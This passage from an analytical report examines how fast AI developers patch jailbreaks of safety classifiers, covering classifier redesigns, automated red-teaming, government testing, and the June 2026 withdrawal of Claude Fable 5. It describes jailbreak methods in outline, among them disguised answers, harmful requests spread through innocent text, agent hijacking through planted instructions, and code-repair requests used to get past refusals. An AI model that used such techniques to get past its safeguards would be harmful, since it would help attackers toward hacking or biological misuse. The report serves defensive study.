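Retraining a classifier on more examples cannot make up for information it never receives. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer without seeing the request. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited this arrangement. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request through innocent material. In the other, the attacker got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the request. Retraining might have helped the answer classifier catch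 particular disguises, but it would still have judged each answer without seeing the request.

The researchers therefore replaced the system with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This used about 50% more computing power. They then reduced the computing power needed with a two-stage system, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity.

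Paid testers attacked all four systems. The researchers counted a flaw as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 28 |
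| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 |

The new design clearly saves a lot of computing, but the evidence that it is more secure is weaker. Testers found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts on the final version. If that version were no stronger than the earlier system, they would have been expected to find about 3.7, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, which is only approximately true. The new design is probably stronger, but one flaw is too few to show by how much.

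Cunningham and colleagues reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. They counted a jailbreak as universal here only if it got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk flaw got answers to at least six, so it would count as universal under the more common definition, which requires only a majority. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

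Redesigns like this belong to the slow tier of repairs, which Anthropic expected to take weeks to months. Meanwhile, a developer can retrain the old classifier against each disguise it sees. This leaves the underlying flaw in place but may still be worth doing, because each disguise tends to make the model less capable. When the researchers tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. They expected attackers to find versions that degrade the answers less.

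The new design may also make some later patches more laborious. A probe works on the internal activity of one particular model, so to patch a jailbreak this way, a developer would presumably have to retrain a separate probe for each model it offers. Probes take very little compute to run, but the developer has to test and release every extra version.

### When machines look for jailbreaks

Anthropic reported in October that a system called Anvil beat the best bounty submission in 23 of 24 comparisons on the company's biological weapons classifiers and matched it in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

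In one of these bounties, according to 智东西, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions. Anvil produced three universal jailbreaks that Anthropic rated above the two best human candidates, on average and in the worst case.

People still found strategies that Anvil missed. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of human and Anvil attacks into 54 strategies, of which 30 appeared in both groups, 18 only among the human attacks and six only among Anvil's. The human-only strategies scored lower on average, but a determined attacker might improve one of them. A developer that closed its bounty and relied on Anvil would risk leaving those 18 strategies untested.

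Fast retraining lets defenders find and fix more jailbreaks before release, when no customer is exposed and nobody is waiting for a patch. They can also attack a patch before they ship it. Anthropic cut the time for an adaptive test from about a day to three hours by building a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. With 40 minutes to train a classifier and three hours to attack it, a team working around the clock could try about six versions of a patch in a day.

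That library covers the classifiers for hidden reasoning. An open-ended search for new biological weapons jailbreaks still took one to two days, compared with the one to two hours that Anthropic allowed for evaluation in 2025. A developer that ran such a search before releasing each patch could not finish a repair in one day. For a jailbreak that is already public, it would be better to release the patch first and search for ways around it afterwards, if the developer is ready to issue a second patch.

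Faster discovery also creates more work for developers. If a system finds new jailbreaks every few days and each release takes a week, reports will arrive faster than developers can release fixes one at a time. Developers can combine several fixes in one release, but a jailbreak found just after a release then has to wait for the next one.

Developers may also be able to automate some of the repair work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct bad behaviour in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 changes to the model's training and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The experiment changed an unreleased model rather than a classifier. A classifier is smaller and quicker to retrain, so a similar system might try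 many candidate patches in a day. Anthropic would still sometimes need days to deploy one.

Attackers can also use automation. UK AISI has developed a fully automated method for producing universal jailbreaks and believes it was the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking those classifiers and found only one fully successful attack.

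An ordinary criminal would have more trouble building something like Anvil. With the normal safeguards left on in the model that drives Anvil, those safeguards blocked up to 97% of its attack sessions, most at the first request. An attacker would therefore need a capable model without such safeguards. Anvil also tends to succeed more often on stronger models, so Anthropic has an advantage as long as its own unprotected models are better than anything attackers can obtain. That advantage will shrink as downloadable models improve.

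If attackers catch up, developers will have much less time for each patch. Suppose an attacker starts looking for a new jailbreak as soon as a patch stops the old one, and the developer learns of each new jailbreak as soon as it works. If the search takes seven weeks and the patch takes five days, the attacker has access about 9% of the time. If automation cuts the search to two days, the attacker has access about 71% of the time, and even a one-day patch only reduces this to 33%.

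To get back below 10%, the developer would have to finish each patch within a little over five hours. Anvil needed two days for jailbreaks on single questions, and a universal one may take longer, so the developer could have more time. It could have less time for hacking, since Anvil needed only half an hour to three and a half hours to break through on each of 24 combinations of task and model. Five hours is enough to train a classifier and run the evaluation that Anthropic described in 2025, but only if the release takes no more than two or three hours.

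## Repairs after UK and US government testing

Developers rarely publish how long a repair took. Some of the best-documented repairs followed tests by UK AISI and CAISI, which examine models under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025, describe this work. OpenAI has described later cases in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Only one repair in the table has a stated time, and the flaws in that case were not universal jailbreaks.

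| Case | Tester | What the tester found | Time to find | Time to fix | Retest by the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Two security flaws that let an attacker hijack a session | Not stated | Within one business day | Not stated |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, May to August 2025 | UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks for biology, and gaps in monitoring | Not stated | Not stated | Repeated rounds, with more testing due after ChatGPT agent's launch |
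| Anthropic's classifiers, up to September 2025 | Both | Universal jailbreaks and other ways past the filters | Not stated | Not stated | Continued access, but no results for particular fixes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | A universal jailbreak for hacking | Six hours | Not stated | Not possible because of a configuration problem |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round | Often hours | Not stated | Each new round found more jailbreaks |

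### One business day for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It can browse websites, run code and act in accounts the user has logged into. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released product, finding two security flaws. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

CAISI first thought the flaws were useless because of other protections in the product. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

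One business day is fast, and the repair seems to have been to a product already in use. But a business day can be three calendar days if the report arrives on a Friday. The attack also differed from a universal jailbreak because its victim was the user, whereas a jailbreak helps the user get forbidden help. It needed several steps to work in sequence, so a developer could stop it by fixing any one of them. Engineers can often remove the exact cause of an ordinary software flaw, but retraining a classifier only makes it better at recognising a kind of attack. OpenAI did not specify which step it fixed or whether CAISI tried the attack again. The case is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI could fix a universal jailbreak in a day.

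### Seven universal jailbreaks before launch

From May 2025, UK AISI worked with OpenAI to look for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, first on prototypes and then on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. UK AISI attacked a version, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds. The early rounds used an older model, o3, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven. When it published the card on 17 July, it had not yet given UK AISI the updated system to test, so at launch customers had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the patches worked.

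The card contains no repair times, but the dates allow a rough upper limit. If testing began no earlier than 1 May, the four successive rounds took at most 11 weeks, so each round of finding and fixing took less than three weeks on average. Any single fix could have been much faster.

By the time GPT-5 came out in August, UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. The repairs were of several kinds:

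- engineering changes to the product
- corrections to how the system enforced OpenAI's policies
- extra training for the classifiers

Some of the flaws were configuration gaps that let harmful material enter or leave the product without passing through moderation. Retraining a classifier can't fix these gaps because the text never reaches it. Engineers have to find the unmoderated route and connect it to moderation, which may take an hour or may require checking every other route as well. The time needed to fix a jailbreak therefore depends on the kind of repair, and OpenAI did not say how long any of these repairs took.

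UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker who triggered that many flags would probably be banned before finishing the jailbreak. The attacker could then open another account, which is why OpenAI has measures against repeat offenders.

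OpenAI described a "rapid remediation protocol" for jailbreaks found after release. A dedicated team reproduces the jailbreak, checks that the safeguards missed it, patches the automated systems, and decides whether the model needs more training. The protocol is meant to cover all universal jailbreaks, but it has no time limit for fixing them.

### GPT-5.5 and a fix that UK AISI could not check

In April 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) records that experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every such request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model uses tools and acts over many steps.

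OpenAI then made "several updates" to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards because the version it was given to test had a configuration problem. In press coverage of UK AISI's own findings, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the same jailbreak, and The Decoder also reported that UK AISI could not verify the result of the updates.

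CNAS dates the discovery to April, and OpenAI published the card on 23 April. If all the updates came before launch, they took at most about three weeks. But patch time is measured until a fix works, and no outsider had confirmed that this one did. The true patch time could be a few days, or the jailbreak might still have worked in some form after release.

The card also states, more reassuringly, that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". Those campaigns were run separately by other outside testers, but a hurried reader could easily think the statement also covers UK AISI's jailbreak.

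OpenAI could probably have corrected a configuration problem by sending another copy. The card does not explain why OpenAI released the model before UK AISI could test it again. The agreement was voluntary, so OpenAI did not have to wait.

### New jailbreaks in every round on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, describes several rounds of testing in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding security flaws and writing code to exploit them.

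By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks. UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. If UK AISI was right, OpenAI could have patched each reported jailbreak promptly and still released a model that an expert could jailbreak again within a day. Fast patching would then be less useful than it appears, because the next jailbreak would be similar to the last.

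The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact on public tests. This weakens one argument for tolerating short delays before a fix, at least for hacking. Anthropic had relied partly on the observation that jailbreaks tend to degrade a model's answers about biological weapons.

OpenAI got a similar result when it tested the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after further mitigations.

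Those before-and-after figures are better evidence of a repair than anything OpenAI published about UK AISI's jailbreaks, but they cover only one unchanging attack. Anthropic's tests with Anvil showed how much results on replayed attacks can overstate a patch's effectiveness.

Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June. OpenAI said it mitigated all their findings before launch, so none of those repairs can have taken longer than 36 days. It did not say outright that it had mitigated all of UK AISI's jailbreaks by then.

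Some of the improvement came from safeguards that also hindered harmless users. OpenAI estimated that the flagship model's safeguards against hacking blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledged that this could hinder people with legitimate requests. It gave them an easy way to retry on a weaker model.

### Retesting old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra

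OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes jailbreak testing by OpenAI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and four private testing organisations. It mentions no test by UK AISI or CAISI, so it does not show whether the people who broke GPT-5.6 in every round found Astra harder to break.

OpenAI reran the old attacks itself, a practice called regression testing. This matters because later changes can undo a fix. A new model may respond differently to an old attack, and a classifier retrained to stop one attack may get worse at stopping another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company was checking all the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods.

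Neither the previously reported hacking jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks led to a qualifying attack on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found further jailbreaks that yielded help with writing exploits. It put mitigations in place and was still testing them at launch. The four private organisations found no jailbreak that both unlocked prohibited behaviour and kept the model capable enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

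OpenAI had also trained the model itself to resist jailbreaks better. On a fixed set of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier flagship. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had the prompts written to beat earlier models. But half of them came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not just learned to recognise its training examples.

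Only customers who moved to the new model received this improvement, eight weeks after GPT-5.6's launch. Training a new model can fix a weakness more fundamentally than updating a classifier, but anyone still using the old model has to rely on the patches.

### Patching one jailbreak or redesigning the safeguards

Anthropic's account most clearly shows the choice between a quick repair and a deep one. Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers to test with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the institutes found flaws before and after deployment. In one case, hidden instructions caused the early classifiers to let exchanges through, and Anthropic patched the flaw.

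In another case, the testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack because it decided that patching "this individual exploit" was not enough.

The bookshop could face the same choice with its assistant. Suppose a customer gets the assistant to reveal the murderer in a simple code that the filter can't decode. In an afternoon, the shop can update the filter to catch that code, but the customer can come back the next day with a different one. Or the shop can rebuild the filter to interpret answers in any code. That takes longer, and the customer can keep reading endings in the meantime unless the shop also blocks the first code.

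Developers that find a deep flaw in a live product should usually block the reported attack quickly and also fix the underlying flaw, reporting the date of each separately. A company that announces only the block may leave a serious weakness open for months. If it announces only the full fix, it may look slow even though it blocked the attack within hours.

Anthropic published neither date. It also did not identify the redesign in its account, although the exchange classifier its researchers described in January 2026 addresses a similar weakness. At least one repair was still in progress when Anthropic published the account. The testers had used an automated system to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic wrote that it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

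OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that a redesign is needed when testers keep finding close variants of jailbreaks the developer has already patched, because more patches of the same kind are unlikely to be enough.

### Testers with special access

UK AISI's testers had help that outside attackers would not get. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, gave them the exact wording of its policies, and showed them in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. In 2025 it had also let them switch off individual safeguards to test the others one at a time. Anthropic gave them live classifier scores, design documents, a record of known vulnerabilities, and unprotected versions of the model. A tester with these resources can see how close a failed attempt came and adjust the next one. An ordinary attacker usually sees only a refusal,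 so the six hours on GPT-5.5 probably understate how long the same jailbreak would take an outsider.

The access probably also speeds up repairs. The institutes' experts can explain why an attack works, and the developer's engineers already know these experts. Anthropic was in daily contact with them during critical phases. A stranger's report may contain little more than a screenshot, so staff have to work out how the attack works before they can begin a repair.

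Many of these repairs also took place before release. At that stage, no customers are exposed, and engineers can change the safeguards drastically without interrupting anyone's work. They don't have to update several cloud platforms one after another. The launch date is a deadline, but the company can postpone it. These conditions make a repair easier but less urgent, and a team might reasonably leave a fix for two weeks that it would finish overnight if the jailbreak were public. Pre-release repairs could therefore take more or less time than repairs to a live product, and nobody has published enough repair times for either to compare them.

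### How long UK AISI needs to find a jailbreak

Published figures for how long a skilled team takes to break a model are easier to find than figures for how long a company takes to fix it. Davies used the time to break a model as his measure of progress in December 2025, though he called it "pretty rough".

The rise he reported, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, probably overstates the real improvement. On the first model, the team used a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes included almost no searching. The time also depended heavily on the developer. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

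Davies attributed the progress to deliberate investment in classifiers and training, because smarter models had not proved much harder to jailbreak. In a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

The reported times to find jailbreaks were no longer in 2026 than in 2025. UK AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6, and CNAS notes that it took hours to jailbreak single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 and days to extend the method to longer tasks. CNAS thinks UK AISI's automated attack research of February 2026 began an era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. Defences may still have improved. The 2026 cases mostly concern hacking, while the five-hour figure from 2025 was for biology. UK AISI's methods also get better each year, so a model that takes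 six hours to break with this year's tools might have taken days with last year's.

An attacker who again starts a new search after every patch has a working jailbreak from the end of each search until the next repair. If each search takes one working day, roughly what UK AISI needed for GPT-5.5, the attacker has a working jailbreak half the time when each repair takes one working day and about 94% of the time when it takes three weeks. If an attacker without special access needs four weeks for each search, those figures fall to about 5% and 43%.

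## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

UK AISI and CAISI reported the flaws they found to developers privately, and developers fixed many of them before launch. But in June 2026 Anthropic had to fix a model that customers were already using, while the US government pressed it to act within hours. The company withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after release, and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier. By Anthropic's account the jailbreak was narrow, not universal, but the dispute was about the same questions of how dangerous a jailbreak is, how quickly the developer must act, and who decides.

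### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone but offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners that defend important software. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request about hacking or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

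Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the new safeguards that week. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, describes the tests in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker might use the same approach to locate weaknesses.

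*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with the White House about something else, and officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, not only Anthropic's.

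At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). What they reported is unclear. CNAS writes that researchers at several companies had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. The export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

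### Whether officials asked for a fix

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is the clearest named source for the claim that Anthropic could have fixed the flaw instead. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote on X the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Herrera and Nolan also report such a demand. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the directive would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access".

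Anthropic's sources, by contrast, described a sudden order to take the models down, with no details of the threat. One told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never before indicated that it considered Fable 5 a danger to national security. That is hard to reconcile with the officials' account of long talks beforehand. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which cites Politico, those talks lasted around 24 hours, and an official called the export controls a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us".

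Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome, and Sacks had clashed with Anthropic before. Officials probably did ask for a fix or a withdrawal, since several sources on the government's side say so and Anthropic has not publicly denied it. It is less clear that they allowed enough time for a fix.

Ninety minutes was too short to deploy a retrained classifier, which can take days. The company could have tried an interim mitigation, such as sending far more coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days, but it mentioned none in either of its public statements about the suspension. Amodei maintained that the flaw was minor, and a company that believes this has little reason to disrupt its customers' work.

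### How serious the flaw was

The administration relied partly on the source of the jailbreak report, a partner it called highly credible. Sacks described the flaw as a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's full hacking abilities. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, cited Politico's reporting that officials felt Amazon's findings gave them "proof" and that Amodei's arguments did not persuade them.

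The government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method, according to a Semafor report summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. If true, this would have been a strong reason to act quickly. But the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic replied that officials had never raised the suspicion with the company.

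Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said it had seen the technique identify a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

By 30 June Anthropic had more detailed results, which showed that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The company also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. All eight other models the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

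These results are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they could not have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do for someone else. If a customer tricks the bookshop's assistant into revealing the ending of a novel that every encyclopedia already summarises, the customer gains nothing, but the same trick might also work on a novel that comes out next month. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. A fuller test would have applied the technique to difficult code with unknown flaws and compared Fable 5 with the other models on that code.

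Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos-level models, but the comparison it published covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Kahn, relying on Moussouris's description, similarly noted that the technique did not unlock the ability that had made Mythos notable, combining several vulnerabilities into a complete attack without human help. On this evidence the flaw was probably minor, but officials had less evidence when they had to decide on 12 June.

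### Test results from UK AISI and CAISI

Anthropic also argued on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and it named UK AISI among the testers. But CNAS, citing the model's system card, reports that UK AISI had jailbroken the model in single exchanges within hours and in longer tasks within days.

Both statements can be true, because a method can keep working throughout a long hacking task without working on many different tasks. The company defined a universal jailbreak as one that unlocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", and UK AISI's method may have worked on too few kinds of task to qualify. CNAS does not call the method universal, though it uses that word for the jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5.

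Even so, the 12 June statement gave too favourable a picture, because Anthropic described the jailbreaks disclosed to it as harmless or minor. A jailbreak that keeps working through long hacking tasks sounds more serious than that, unless Anthropic had already fixed it or it unlocked only harmless work. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that breaking the hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", although UK AISI's experts had needed only days.

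Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong" both before and after the repair. Their judgement of the original safeguards is striking because CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which had issued the directive. But the public learned of it from an announcement by Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to sound reassuring. Strong safeguards can also have a gap, so CAISI's praise does not establish how serious this one was.

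### The case for and against the withdrawal

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it, and the signers included employees of Nvidia, Google and Adobe. They argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, since other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way. They also thought it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while rivals were advancing quickly.

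Moussouris, who signed the letter, objected to treating the technique as a jailbreak. Defenders constantly need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she considered helping with this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for security. She also expected many models outside US export controls to match Fable 5 within months, so the controls would hold back defenders without stopping attackers.

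Moussouris was unusually well placed to judge the finding because she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. She had also helped renegotiate earlier export controls on hacking software, whose broad wording had threatened to delay ordinary security work. However, she read the report at Anthropic's request, and she said other signers of the letter had not read it. Their support is good evidence of how much defenders valued the model, but weak evidence about this flaw.

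The letter's two main arguments are also in tension. If Fable 5 was no better than other models at this work, defenders could switch to those and lose little. If losing it hurt them, it must have offered something the others did not, and attackers might want that too. The signers could reply that Fable 5 was better at repairing code but no better at attacking it. That may be right, but a model that repairs flaws better because it understands them better will often be better at finding them too.

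The case for the withdrawal rests on what officials could know at the time. A partner they trusted had found a gap in the safeguards of a model whose underlying abilities Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. An earlier Mythos model had been the first to complete both simulated networks that UK AISI uses to test hacking ability. Officials could not quickly establish how large the gap was, and Anthropic insisted it was small. Customers can recover from a few days without a model, but a serious attack on a bank or a power grid may do lasting damage. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wants them to follow a transparent process set out in law.

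This is a good argument for a short pause, but the directive went much further. It covered Mythos 5, which vetted defenders were already using with fewer safeguards, so a gap in Fable 5's safeguards was a poor reason to take it from them. It also singled out users by nationality, although the jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American criminal. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the government's letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because the powers the government used were not designed for AI systems that people use over the internet.

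The government also had other reasons for distrust. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 went on sale, after Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the decision rested on objective security concerns. The 12 June directive may therefore be a poor measure of how urgently the government thinks developers should fix jailbreaks in general.

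A pause of a few days on Fable 5 alone would have been easier to defend. CAISI could have used that time to run Amazon's tests on weaker models, and the results would have settled much of the dispute.

### The new classifier and its costs

Anthropic fixed a flaw that it considered minor. It worked with the government to train the classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases by Anthropic's own measurement. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, as it does with the launch classifiers.

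That arrangement limits what the repair can achieve. Anthropic had found in tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration of an attack, so someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same help from the weaker model. The repair makes a difference only if the technique would have gotten help from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 cannot give, and Anthropic and the government could not agree on whether it would have.

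The increase in blocked harmless coding requests is more certain, though Anthropic did not publish a figure for it. The earlier rate of under 5% of sessions covers all of Fable 5's launch classifiers, so it doesn't measure how much this classifier added. Even if the average increase is small, it could be large for programmers who repair code all day.

The change also reversed what Anthropic had been doing before the suspension. In an announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company had told users that it was adjusting its hacking and biology classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. The new classifier catches some debugging and patching, although SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic considers such work benign and does not aim to block all searching for vulnerabilities.

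Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Her first prediction was wrong if blocking the reported technique counts as a fix. Anthropic's own account supports her second prediction. In July she was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails", and argued that the flaws remain in the software whether or not a model will help people find them.

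### How long the repair took

Anthropic wrote that it "moved quickly" but did not publish the date the new classifier was ready, so the public dates give only rough limits on when it was ready.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technique worked on a public model | Release on 9 June | Withdrawal late on 12 June | Under four days |
| Fable 5 was offline | Late on 12 June | 1 July | 18 to 19 days |
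| Amazon's report to the return of Fable 5 | Between 9 and 11 June | 1 July | 20 to 22 days |
| Work on the new classifier | Unknown | 30 June at the latest | Unknown, at most three weeks |

Talks with the government account for at least part of the delay. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

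The return of Mythos 5 is the best hint that the talks determined how long the suspension lasted. Mythos 5 lacks the strict safeguards that the new classifier was meant to improve, so it presumably didn't need the classifier, but its users still waited two weeks. Anthropic also wrote on 30 June that it had spent the past two weeks reviewing Amazon's report and evidence with the government and other partners.

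The repair and the talks also overlapped, because the company trained the classifier in consultation with officials and CAISI tested the result. An outside check is a legitimate part of a repair, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without completing one. But a company working alone would not have had to wait for officials to agree on terms, and that wait was separate from the repair. The classifier could have been ready within the first week or only at the end of June.

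Withdrawing Fable 5 also made the repair much less urgent, because nobody could use the technique on the model while it was offline. The exposure window was therefore under four days, although customers waited about three weeks for a repaired model. If Anthropic had kept the model running and repaired it within the one to ten days it estimated in 2025, the technique might have stayed usable for longer. Publicity would have made that more dangerous, because by 15 June people arguing about the decision had described the technique in the press, and anyone could have tried it.

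The government and Anthropic had not agreed on a repair deadline before the flaw appeared. The government improvised its 90-minute deadline, and Anthropic had made no promise about how quickly it would fix a narrow jailbreak. They also had no shared way to rate the flaw's severity, so each used its own. If Sacks and his colleagues were right about the severity, even a day was too long, but if Anthropic was right, the repair could have waited for a routine update, or the company could have decided against it because of the extra requests it would block.

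They may also have disagreed about what would count as a fix. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan relay, officials insisted in mid-June on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, so no developer could have met that standard. By the end of the month, the government had accepted a classifier that lets through up to 1% of attempts at one known technique. Moving from the first standard to the second may have taken some of the 18 days.

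Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale with other companies and promising faster action on the worst jailbreaks. Such a scale could shorten these disputes if governments also accept it. But a deadline that depends on severity can't start until someone has rated the jailbreak, and on 12 June the two sides disagreed about the rating. They would also have needed an interim rule, such as which restrictions the developer must apply while someone independent runs the tests.

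## Severity ratings and promised speeds of response

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on 2 July, the day after Fable 5 returned. The scale covers only hacking, and Anthropic proposes to use it to decide how strongly to respond to each new jailbreak. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

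### How the scale works

A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
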